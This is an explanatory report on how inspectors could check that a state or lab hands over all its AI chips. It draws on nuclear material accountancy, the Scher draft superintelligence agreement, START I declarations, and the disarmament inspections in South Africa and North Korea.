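# Reconciling AI chip inventories when a state or lab hands over its compute

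## What is handed over, and what must be declared?

Reconciling an AI chip inventory means checking that the chips a state or company gives up are all the chips it had. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Developers of the most capable models need many thousands of these expensive chips at once, and only a few companies make them. This makes the chips easier to count than software or expertise, and many proposals for controlling AI start with them.

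A handover is a transfer of control over chips to another party, the custodian, which is then responsible for them. A company might hand its chips to its own government, by agreement or because a law requires it. A state might hand chips to an international body, or two rival states might place theirs under joint control. The party giving up the chips submits a declaration, a list of its chips and the sites that hold them. Inspectors then check whether the list is accurate and complete.

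No state or company has yet fully handed over its compute, so anyone designing the check has to work from written proposals, treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and what investigators have learned about chip smuggling.

### Chips, clusters and a common unit

Manufacturers mount several AI chips in a server, a metal chassis that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network cards. One common model carries eight Nvidia H100s. Operators stack servers in racks and connect the racks with fast cables to form a cluster, a group of chips that can share one task. A data center is a building that houses one or more clusters. These levels are less distinct in newer products. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, links 72 chips in a single rack that behaves much like one large server. The word "chip" is also ambiguous, because recent Nvidia GPUs join two pieces of silicon in one package. Counting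 racks, servers, packages and pieces of silicon will give four different totals for the same room, so the parties have to agree which of these the declaration lists.

Chips also differ in speed, so analysts add up different models by converting them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI hardware, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

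*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit differently, by 16-bit speed, at 989 trillion operations per second. It also gives an alternative, a "total processing performance" of 15,824, which is that speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits (989 × 16). The two methods agree for the H100. They can give different results for a chip whose 8-bit speed is not about double its 16-bit speed, and a negotiator could exploit the difference.

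A total in H100-equivalents also doesn't show which chips are missing. A shortfall of 2,300 H100-equivalents could mean 2,300 missing H100s or 1,000 missing TPUv7s. Inspectors therefore need a physical count of each model. They can then convert any gap to H100-equivalents to judge how much it matters.

### Owning, housing and using

A chip's owner, the company that rents it out and its user may be three different organisations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and instead rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.19 million. If either company had declared only the chips it owned, even an honest declaration would have omitted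 nearly all the compute it used.

Google DeepMind's parent company owns an enormous fleet of chips, but part of it serves cloud customers and part runs Google's other products. A list of Google's chips would therefore be very different from a list of DeepMind's. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders know little about how the fleet is divided.

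SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Microsoft, as Epoch AI notes, takes some capacity from smaller cloud firms and rents it to its own customers. Ownership can also be shared, since outside investors or the data center's developer may hold part of the hardware through a joint venture. Some clusters also serve as collateral for loans. Epoch's analysts assign ownership without strict legal criteria, which is acceptable for research but not for a legal declaration.

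A lab that rents chips can give up its rental contract, but not the chips themselves. If the cloud provider takes no part in the handover, it can rent the same hardware to someone else the next day. The chips will be counted twice if both companies declare them, and missed if each leaves the declaration to the other. The simplest remedy is probably to make one organisation responsible for declaring each chip. It makes sense to choose the organisation that houses the chip, because inspectors will go there anyway, and it can name the owner and the user beside each entry.

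States face a similar difficulty. Governments outside the United States have backed "sovereign AI" projects that made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of them. A state that declares its compute will therefore mostly be declaring private property. Some of that compute will also be abroad, because the large American cloud companies commonly build data centers in other countries and Chinese companies can rent capacity offshore.

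Weapons treaties already deal with cross-border property. Under *Article III* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, each member state must declare the weapons it owns or possesses and any in a place under its jurisdiction or control. It must separately report another state's weapons on its territory if they are in a place that the other state controls. The OPCW's *A. Declarations*, part of the convention's verification annex, requires the host state to arrange that declaration with the other state or explain why it failed to. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly cover peaceful nuclear activities in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "under its control anywhere", according to the safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022), the international nuclear inspectorate. A chip declaration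 on this model would cover both a foreign company's cluster on home soil and a domestic company's cluster overseas. Some chips would be declared twice, but inspectors could remove the duplicates if every chip carried an identifier.

Chips that are not yet running, or no longer running, also complicate the count. Suppose a lab owns 50,000 chips in its own building, rents 400,000, keeps 5,000 spares in a storeroom, has 20,000 in transit, and has ordered another 100,000. It could defend answers from 50,000 to 575,000 when asked how many chips it has, depending on which of these it counts.

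Chips in transit, spares and open orders each need their own rule. Chips in transit can be missing from both the seller's and the buyer's inventories, because vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which is sometimes a server assembler. Epoch AI adds that installation in a data center can take further weeks or months. Spares belong on the list because they work as well as installed chips. An open order is only a contract, but its chips may reach the old owner a month after the handover. Open orders therefore need a separate list, and the custodian needs the right to take over or cancel them.

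### What a usable declaration contains

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two basic steps: locate the chips at an initial point in time, through self-reports and physical inspection, then keep monitoring them. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because the chip supply chain is narrow, whereas covert sites may be hard to detect and advances in distributed training allow many separate data centers to act as one. Tracking chips requires a declaration that describes the chips themselves, not just a list of buildings with rough totals. It must include at least the following:

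- A cut-off date, meaning one moment at which the whole list is supposed to be true. Without it, a server that moves between two sites during the count can appear at both or at neither.
- The model and quantity of the chips, since both speed and resale value depend on the model.
- An identifier for each chip, normally a serial number.
- The site, down to the building and preferably the rack.
- The owner and, where they differ, the organisations that house and use the chip.
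- All receipts and disposals since a starting date, including sales, returns, losses and scrapped units.

START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range nuclear arms, had close equivalents to several of these entries. Each side supplied data current as of the date the treaty took effect. According to the US State Department's *Notification Protocol* for the treaty, each side then had to report any change within five days, giving the number and type of items, their location, the date and, for missiles on mobile launchers, the unique identifier. Mobile missiles are hard to tell apart without identifiers, and so are chips small enough to carry in a suitcase.

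Inspectors need the history of receipts and disposals more than any other entry, but it is also the one a declaring party is most likely to resist. The history lets them subtract what the party got rid of from what it bought and look for the rest, whereas a snapshot can only be compared with the chips in front of them. They can also check each receipt against the seller's books. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare transfers going back to 1 January 1946. Chips would need a much shorter period because, as Scher and colleagues observe, an AI chip's working life is typically only a few years.

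How detailed the declarations must be is debatable. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a chip registry, a database that records each chip's identifier, owner and location and every change in them. They regard chip-by-chip declaration as helpful but not strictly necessary. That is reasonable for their purpose of overseeing computing by clusters of thousands of chips. In a handover, though, totals alone would let a party cover a shortfall at one site with chips borrowed from another.

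### A worked case: the Scher draft

The most detailed text for testing these ideas is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The agreement is meant to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. A coalition led by the United States and China would run it through a technical body. The drafters concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they call their numbers best guesses.

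Under Article V, every set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a facility that the party has declared to the technical body and that other parties can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own more than that. The rule also covers any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. The drafters considered training time when they set the threshold. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the amount of training that the agreement bans outright.

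Each party has 120 days from entry into force to locate, inventory and consolidate all such clusters. By the same deadline, it must submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available", and the connections between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips within a country or across a border requires at least 14 days' notice and the technical body's prior approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Emergency transfers can go ahead before these steps, but notice must be given as soon as practicable.

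Defective, surplus and retired chips count as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction. Parties may not destroy them without oversight or salvage their parts without permission. Without these rules, a party could account for any missing chip by claiming that it had failed and been thrown away.

Unlike a full handover, the draft does not require governments to take ownership. Large data centers may stay where they are, in private hands and under monitoring, while the owners of smaller clusters may have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely. The coalition takes control of where the chips go and what they may be used for.

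The register also lacks some information needed to reconcile an inventory. It doesn't list owners or past receipts and disposals, although the technical body may demand custody records for transfers and inspectors may check documents during consolidation. The draft also sets no cut-off date at the start, so chips may legally be moved during the four months before the first register is due, and some could be hidden in that time. The draft forbids concealing chips or splitting up clusters to get under the limit, but inspectors would have no record of the first day to check against. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, allows 30 days for its declarations. The drafters discuss a faster, staged version, in which parties would declare and centralise data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, but they worry that stages would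 give states more opportunities to hide chips.

The 16-chip limit makes reconciliation harder because smaller stockpiles may lawfully stay outside declared sites, as long as nobody links them, gathers them or rotates them to avoid monitoring. A thousand offices with 15 H100s each would hold 15,000 chips that appear on no register. The drafters do not expect many such chips, but an inspector who compares the register with sales records will find all of them missing and will have to work out which absences are permitted and which are suspicious.

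### Why states may not want to list their sites

An adversary could use a complete list of a country's AI data centers to plan military strikes. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they consider ownership declarations less sensitive than records of what the chips do, which would contain a lab's models and algorithms. A government asked to sign would notice that the Scher draft lists it as an advantage of consolidation that concentrated chips are easier to watch and, if a party breaks the agreement, easier to disable. The government might also have military or intelligence clusters whose existence it has never admitted.

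The Soviet Union had similar worries about missile bases, and START I addressed them by having the two governments share site details with each other but not with the public. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, the coordinates of American facilities were normally unclassified, but Moscow wanted to keep the public from seeing its own. The two governments therefore put coordinates and site diagrams in a separate agreement, which they signed on 31 July 1991 and agreed not to publish. They exchanged the first diagrams on 30 August, and the analysis records that the US Senate received copies.

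Later rules extended the secrecy to routine updates. Under the US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), neither side could ever publish the coordinates in a notification or the identifiers of mobile missiles, but much of the remaining data could be released after three months. New START, the successor treaty, was looser and let each side publish data on its own forces, according to *Where is the New START data* (2011), though coordinates, identifiers and site diagrams seem to have needed mutual consent.

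Baker and colleagues argue that fear of targeting need not block a chip agreement, because two hostile powers told each other where their nuclear weapons were under START I. This is good evidence that such an exchange is possible, but weaker evidence that states would accept one for chips. Both parties to START I could retaliate against an attack on the sites they had listed, while a chip agreement might require dozens of countries without that protection to report to a shared body. However, the largest AI data centers are conspicuous and the press has reported on many of them, so the sites that are still secret are mainly smaller or military ones. Keeping declarations confidential also makes verification harder, because journalists and independent researchers cannot point out what is missing from a list they have never seen.

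### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything on it exists as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips, and inspectors find all 100,000 in the right racks with the right serial numbers. The declaration is correct, but if the company has 120,000 chips, it is incomplete, and inspecting those racks would not reveal the other 20,000. A declaration can also be complete but incorrect, for example if a company lists every chip it has but gets the model wrong on 500 of them.

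Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by visiting the sites it lists. To check that it is complete, they need information the declaring party did not supply, such as sellers' records, intelligence or an employee's account.

Baker and colleagues ask for declarations that are correct and complete, and they divide the search for omissions into two tasks. The first is to account for the known clusters, so that no declared chips do large-scale work their owner has not reported. The second is to find hidden clusters, which may stand alone or occupy an undeclared part of a data center that inspectors already visit. Counting chips is not enough for the first task, because a chip can be present and still be running something forbidden. This risk shrinks after a full handover, when the custodian controls the machines, but it remains under an arrangement like the Scher draft, where owners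 keep operating their chips. In both cases the count has to come first, since nobody can account for a cluster's work without knowing how many chips are in it.

For a custodian, the most important part of completeness is finding hidden clusters, and the difficulty depends on how small a cluster the parties care about. Baker and colleagues focus on clusters of thousands of high-end chips, while Scher and colleagues focus on any above 16 H100-equivalents. The right threshold depends on how much missing compute could support a violation. Baker and colleagues also warn that a party that means to cheat will choose whichever task gives it the best chance of escaping detection, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. A flawless count at the declared sites adds little if the search for undeclared ones is poor. The system can be even weaker than this rule suggests, because a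 party might hide a modest number of chips, misuse a modest number of declared ones, and stay below the alarm level on both.

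## How does nuclear accountancy detect missing material?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has compared declarations with physical counts since its first field inspection in 1962, mainly through nuclear material accountancy. A plant's operator records all the uranium and plutonium that enters and leaves, regularly measures what is left, and reports any difference between the records and the measurements. Inspectors check the records and repeat some of the measurements. This system is the closest working model for reconciling a chip inventory. It has a good record at declared plants, but several states built secret facilities that it failed to reveal.

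### One accounting period

A reprocessing plant, for example, dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. The operator first divides the plant into material balance areas. The chemical process might be one area and the vault for finished plutonium another. Under the IAEA's rules, the operator must be able to measure all nuclear material that crosses an area's boundary and, when it takes stock, all the material inside.

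An accounting period runs from one stocktaking to the next, often about a year. Suppose the operator of a single-area plant measures 500 kg of plutonium at the start. During the year it receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel and removes 7,900 kg, mostly as finished product and partly as measured waste. The records now imply that 600 kg should be present. This is the book inventory. At the end of the year the operator measures again and finds 570 kg, the physical inventory. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

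MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

MUF = 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 570 = 30 kg

Positive material unaccounted for (MUF) is an apparent loss, and negative MUF is an apparent gain. Each period's closing inventory becomes the next period's opening inventory, so if the operator overstates it, MUF is too low in the first period and too high by the same amount in the next. Inspectors therefore also look at the running total of MUF over several years.

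Material in transit gets a separate check. When a container moves between areas, the sender states its contents and the receiver measures them. If the sender states 100 kg and the receiver finds 95 kg, the shipper/receiver difference is 5 kg. Some disagreement is normal, especially for spent fuel, because a reactor operator may have calculated its plutonium content from the power the reactor generated. Inspectors also add up these differences over time, because a run of small losses could hide a diversion, the removal of material for weapons or an unknown purpose.

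A dishonest operator can try to hide a theft in several ways. It can take a small amount, keep truthful books and hope that inspectors blame the MUF on imprecise measurement. It can leave the stolen material on the books, which inspectors can discover only by measuring the containers themselves. It can invent removals, such as by overstating the plutonium thrown away as waste. It can also borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection, which is why inspectors sometimes visit two plants at once.

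### Significant quantities and timeliness

The missing 30 kg matters because a bomb needs much less. The model agreement for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to the "timely detection" of diverted "significant quantities" but defines neither term. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of technical experts spent several years quantifying these terms, the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm.

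A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material at which the IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It includes an allowance for losses during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA also estimates each material's conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb.

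| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built the necessary factories and tested the process. They leave out transport and final assembly.

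Conversion times guide how often inspectors visit. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives typical intervals of one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Even one month looks too long for plutonium metal, because a state that took some the day after an inspection could finish making metal parts for a bomb weeks before the next one. Baker also reports criticism that modern enrichment technology has made the intervals outdated, and that a bomb might need only an eighth to a half of the official significant quantity.

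### Measurement error and false alarms

The example plant has lost track of almost four significant quantities, but its inspectors would probably not raise an alarm. Nobody can measure tonnes of plutonium exactly when it is dissolved in tanks, stuck to pipes and mixed into waste. Some errors are random and shrink when the operator repeats a measurement. Others are systematic, such as those from a scale that always reads 1% too high.

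Inspectors combine these errors into one figure, the standard error of the MUF. In the 1970s, the IAEA adopted values for it that the agency considers achievable in normal operation: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate waste stores. For 8,000 kg of plutonium in reprocessing, the standard error would be 80 kg, so an honest operator could easily report a MUF of 30 kg.

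Inspectors set a threshold for the MUF, and a MUF above it raises an alarm. A lower threshold allows them to detect more losses but also causes more false alarms, when nothing is missing. The detection probability is the chance that a loss of a given size will raise the alarm.

Suppose inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold lies 1.645 standard errors above zero:

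1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 132 kg

A true loss of exactly 132 kg would cross the threshold only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. For a 95% detection probability, the loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. If someone took one, the probability of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%. To detect that loss 95% of the time, the operator would need a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of what the plant handles.

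The assumed false alarm rate is also higher than usual. The IAEA generally uses a small value such as 1%, because every alarm starts an investigation and may cast suspicion on an innocent state. At 1%, the detectable loss rises to about 318 kg, or 40 significant quantities.

The problem is mostly the plant's size. With the same 1% error, inspectors could detect a loss of just over 3 kg at a plant that handled 100 kg a year. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* concludes that states should forbid large commercial plants that handle weapon-usable plutonium unless there are highly credible assurances that inspectors would detect all significant diversions in time. The arithmetic of the annual balance supports this worry, but inspectors also have other tools.

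### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container. Some seals have a fibre-optic loop and an electronic log of each opening, while simpler ones carry unique markings that are hard to copy. Inspectors must examine the container too, because a thief could leave the seal intact and cut through the back. Cameras cover the surrounding area. These measures are meant to preserve what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, which lets inspectors rely on the last measurement if nobody has touched the material since.

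Suppose the example plant stores its finished plutonium in sealed cans. Inspectors can then check whether any can has been opened or is missing, and the 80 kg error doesn't affect the result. They also needn't remeasure every can. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, because a worker may have damaged it by accident, so inspectors measure the can's contents to see whether any plutonium is missing. Where measurement is difficult, they normally use two independent safeguards, such as a seal and a camera. These methods help little with plutonium flowing through pipes, where the accounts are weakest.

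For that material, the operator can close the balance more often. In a month the plant handles about 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. The smallest loss that inspectors could detect with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate falls to about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. This figure is optimistic because it ignores how hard it is to measure the material inside the equipment while the plant is running. In near-real-time accountancy, the most intensive version, the operator keeps continuous records and estimates whatever it can't measure directly.

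Frequent balances work best against a sudden theft. A thief who took 2 kg a month would have three significant quantities after a year, and each monthly test would have only about a 9% chance of raising an alarm. Adding up the monthly balances helps only if the errors are random, since systematic errors accumulate to the same 80 kg. Frequent testing also raises the risk of false alarms, since twelve independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

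### Why accountancy missed secret plants

All four terms in the MUF formula refer to material the operator has declared. If a state secretly mines uranium and sends it to a hidden plant, none of those terms changes. The accounts at every declared plant can therefore balance while the state builds a bomb elsewhere.

The standard agreements of the 1970s, called comprehensive safeguards agreements, required states to declare all nuclear material in peaceful use. But the full inspection procedures began only after mining and ore processing, and routine inspections covered agreed points within declared facilities. Inspectors could request a special inspection elsewhere, but they first had to consult the state.

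Baker finds that Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all pursued nuclear weapons through secret facilities while such agreements were in force, and that these inspections failed to reveal the facilities. (Iran denies seeking a weapon.) Iraq came close to succeeding in the early 1990s. The IAEA concluded that a destroyed building in Syria had "very likely" been a reactor, but only several years after Israel bombed it. One clue was a large purchase of barite, a dense mineral. Syria told inspectors that the barite was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

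The negotiators had left this gap partly on purpose. Experts whom Baker cites think the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, though these accounts offer little evidence for this. Concern for national sovereignty also seems to have limited the inspectors' powers.

By contrast, there is no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a declared plant under one of these agreements. Inspections may have deterred states, or secret plants may have been easier to use. The lack of known cases is also limited evidence that none occurred, because at the largest plants the annual balance alone would probably have missed a diversion of that size.

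### What the Additional Protocol added

After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the model Additional Protocol, an optional supplement. States that adopt it must also report on their uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and other buildings on nuclear sites. A secret programme needs some of these too, so a state hiding such a programme must make more statements that inspectors can test.

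The protocol also lets inspectors visit the additional sites at 24 hours' notice and ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country. But Baker explains that a state may say it is unable to admit inspectors for sampling at a location outside its declarations, provided it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means, such as access to an adjacent site.

Environmental sampling is useful because nuclear work leaves traces. An inspector wipes a surface with a very clean cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show what kind of material people handled there, even if they have since removed the equipment. While Iran was applying the protocol, inspectors sampled three suspected sites and found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. Foreign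 governments had pointed out at least some of the sites. Baker thinks the IAEA needs such tips because it has no comprehensive method of its own for finding hidden plants.

The Iranian case is almost the only real test. Baker knows of no state that has built a secret plant for making or processing nuclear fuel while the Additional Protocol applied to it, but the record is short and includes few attempts, so it proves little. The IAEA is careful about what it concludes. Hiroshima for Peace reports that, for 2021, the agency found that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 72 countries. It was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared in another 60. In 45 countries with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, it concluded only that the declared material had remained in peaceful use.

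The countries with nuclear weapons are another exception. They include the United States and China, the two countries whose chips would matter most. These states voluntarily offer selected facilities for inspection. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA drew conclusions for 2024 only about material in those facilities and noted that the states could withdraw it. The IAEA has therefore never established a complete inventory of nuclear material for either the United States or China.

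### Where chips differ

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium. The IAEA distinguishes plants that process loose material from places such as fuel stores, where the material stays in separate items. Chips belong in the second category, where material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero and any other result calls for an investigation.

The same formula works for a data center. If one starts with 100,000 chips, receives 12,000 and ships 3,000, it should hold 109,000. The chip gap is the number expected minus the number counted, so if inspectors count 108,940, the gap is 60. That is under 0.06% of the total, far less than the normal error at a plutonium plant, but here there is no measurement error that could account for it. With good records, the operator can also identify the missing chips by serial number. Nuclear inspectors can do the same for fuel assemblies, but not for plutonium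 in a tank.

The remaining errors are mostly in the records. A clerk may enter a delivery twice, or a technician may replace a faulty chip without recording it. A dishonest owner can invent disposals, much as a plant operator can invent waste. If the opening inventory was false, even a perfect count of the chips in the building won't show whether any are missing.

Sellers' records are more useful for checking chip inventories than for checking nuclear material, because a state can mine its own uranium, but very few states could secretly manufacture advanced chips in large numbers.

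Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. The equivalent of the nuclear inventory list is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", in which a developer or data center operator lists its chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand it. A handover would remove much of that objection, since the custodian would presumably have this power. However, the report covers only hardware in use, and it supplies only the closing inventory, without the receipts and disposals that a balance needs.

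Krawec also recommends copying how the IAEA compares what states report, what inspectors find and what other sources show. For AI, these would be voluntary disclosures, third-party inspections or monitoring, and open sources such as company announcements and shipping data. This comparison is probably more useful to a custodian than any single form, since the failures in Iraq and elsewhere came from relying too heavily on state reports and inspections.

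A significant quantity is harder to set for chips than for plutonium. The IAEA can keep using 8 kg because the physics of plutonium doesn't change. Chips lose value as they wear out and faster models replace them, so a gap of 1,000 chips from several years ago may matter little. But developers also learn to train a given model with less computing, which makes each remaining chip more dangerous. Baker notes that a computing threshold should ideally change as algorithms become more efficient. The parties would have to renegotiate the number regularly.

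The time allowed for detecting a loss also has to be set differently for chips. Stolen plutonium needs chemical processing and machining, whereas a diverted chip is ready to use once it has a server, power, cooling and a network. How soon it can do harm depends on how many other chips it works with. If 16 H100s need about two years for a training run that the Scher draft bans, 1,600 would need about a week, assuming the larger cluster is equally efficient. An annual inventory might be frequent enough for 16 chips, but it would be far too slow for 1,600.

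Seals and cameras suit idle chips better than running ones. A custodian could seal crates of spares, or idle servers awaiting collection, and trust the earlier count. Running servers break down and technicians have to open them, so inspectors would often find seals broken for innocent reasons.

Chips are also easier to smuggle out. Plutonium and uranium emit radiation, so detectors at a plant's gate can detect some of the material being moved. Chips emit none, so guards would have to search bags and vehicles. The United States and the Soviet Union posted monitors outside a few of each other's missile plants, but those monitors only had to check objects big enough to hold a missile. The later New START treaty dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

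The biggest disadvantage for chip inspectors is that chips, once removed, leave behind nothing like the uranium particles found in Iran. A running cluster gives off heat and draws power, but both stop when someone switches it off. If a company clears 10,000 chips out of a warehouse before inspectors arrive, swabbing the shelves won't show that the chips were there. Inspectors would therefore depend even more than the IAEA does on sales records, informants and intelligence.

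Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic about verifying rules on large-scale AI training. Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspecting data centers would be no more than those of nuclear inspections, for which the IAEA had a budget of about $150 million in 2022. This optimism depends on preparation, including secure ways to inspect chips without exposing what they are running. Baker also advises states to set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers they can expand quickly, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Speed would matter more for chips than it did for uranium. The model Additional Protocol came six years after the 1991 discoveries in Iraq, and after a similar delay many of the chips in the original declaration would be obsolete.

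## What happened when inspectors checked past disarmament declarations?

South Africa, North Korea and Iraq all gave inspectors declarations in the early 1990s, and inspectors found discrepancies in all three. South Africa answered questions until most of its discrepancies were resolved. North Korea refused to open the sites that might have explained its discrepancies. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons before inspectors could count them.

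### South Africa: rebuilding fifteen years of production

South Africa began producing highly enriched uranium in 1978 and built six nuclear bombs and the core of a seventh. In February 1990 its president ordered officials to dismantle them. By 6 September 1991 they had melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. The country's safeguards agreement took effect ten days later, and on 30 October it sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The list included a large stock of highly enriched uranium but didn't mention bombs. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections in South Africa and Iraq, points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that South Africa had no duty to say where the material came from or what it was for.

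Inspectors could measure the uranium a country declared, but to check whether it had declared everything, they had to work out how much it had ever made. An enrichment plant splits uranium into a small stream richer in uranium-235 and a large leftover stream, called depleted uranium. The uranium-235 in the two streams, plus any losses, should equal the uranium-235 that went in. If someone has secretly removed enriched uranium, the total will fall short.

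According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa first offered only the operating records of its closed pilot plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium. The inspectors wanted more, so South Africa supplied accounts for the pilot plant and a larger second plant, a history of uranium imports, its own yearly loss figures and the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. Its agreement with the IAEA required it to keep records for only five years, but it had kept many from as far back as the mid-1970s.

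The uranium-235 balance didn't close at either plant, and the inspectors thought poor bookkeeping might be the cause. Managers saw little financial value in depleted uranium, so they had never set up a formal programme to check how they measured it. They had also been unwilling to stop production to measure what was inside the equipment. The inspectors considered the corporation's yearly loss figures too uncertain to use.

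The inspectors also checked the declaration with a method that relied less on the depleted uranium. They used records of electricity use, breakdowns and working equipment to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made. Production stopped completely between August 1979 and July 1981, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) notes that technical problems kept the output of weapon-grade uranium below expectations. An inspector who multiplied the plant's planned output by its years of operation would have overestimated production and wrongly concluded that uranium was missing.

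After four more visits and a review of many thousands of records, the team had substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA allowed for the uncertainty normal in old records and found it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent with the uranium fed in, and that the declared stock matched what the plant could have produced. Neither report gives the size of the discrepancy, before or after, so an outsider can't tell how much uranium could have been hidden within the remaining uncertainty. The inspectors left the second plant's discrepancy for later because that plant was designed for low-enriched uranium.

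In 1992, inspectors reported no sign of undeclared nuclear facilities or material in South Africa. They had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert, where they saw a metal building and found no evidence of nuclear testing. On 24 March 1993, the president announced that the country had had a nuclear weapons programme, a day after officials finished destroying most of the secret documents. That year the inspectors learned that Vastrap had two shafts dug for underground tests. Their finding was accurate, because South Africa had never tested a bomb there, but they had not discovered what the site was for during their visit.

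The agency then compared the weapons programme's records with the corporation's accounts and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium had come back. It checked the identification numbers on other surviving parts against logbooks that recorded how each bomb was built. Nobody had logged the natural and depleted uranium that went into the programme, or how workers took apart the first device. The inspectors accepted these gaps because they had found no sign that substantial amounts were missing.

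Kelley estimates that the weapons work took about 30 person-days in the field, while reconciling the uranium took hundreds. The agency finished checking the original list by 1995, but it did not conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. It continued measuring uranium in waste until 2012.

### North Korea: two gloves that didn't match

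North Korea submitted its declaration on 4 May 1992. It said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged reactor fuel. Apart from that, it admitted only to an experiment in the 1970s that had yielded a few grams.

Separating plutonium from spent fuel also leaves radioactive waste. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should have matching isotopes. The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council that North Korea's samples didn't match (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared and waste that inspectors hadn't seen. The analysis also suggested that the country had separated plutonium several times, not once.

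Blix could not say whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. North Korea could have blamed a difference in quantity alone on faulty scales, and Blix acknowledged that first declarations often contain mistakes. But faulty scales could not explain why North Korea had declared one round of separation when the samples indicated several. A few samples were therefore enough to cast doubt on North Korea's whole account of its plutonium production, even though they revealed little about the size of the stock.

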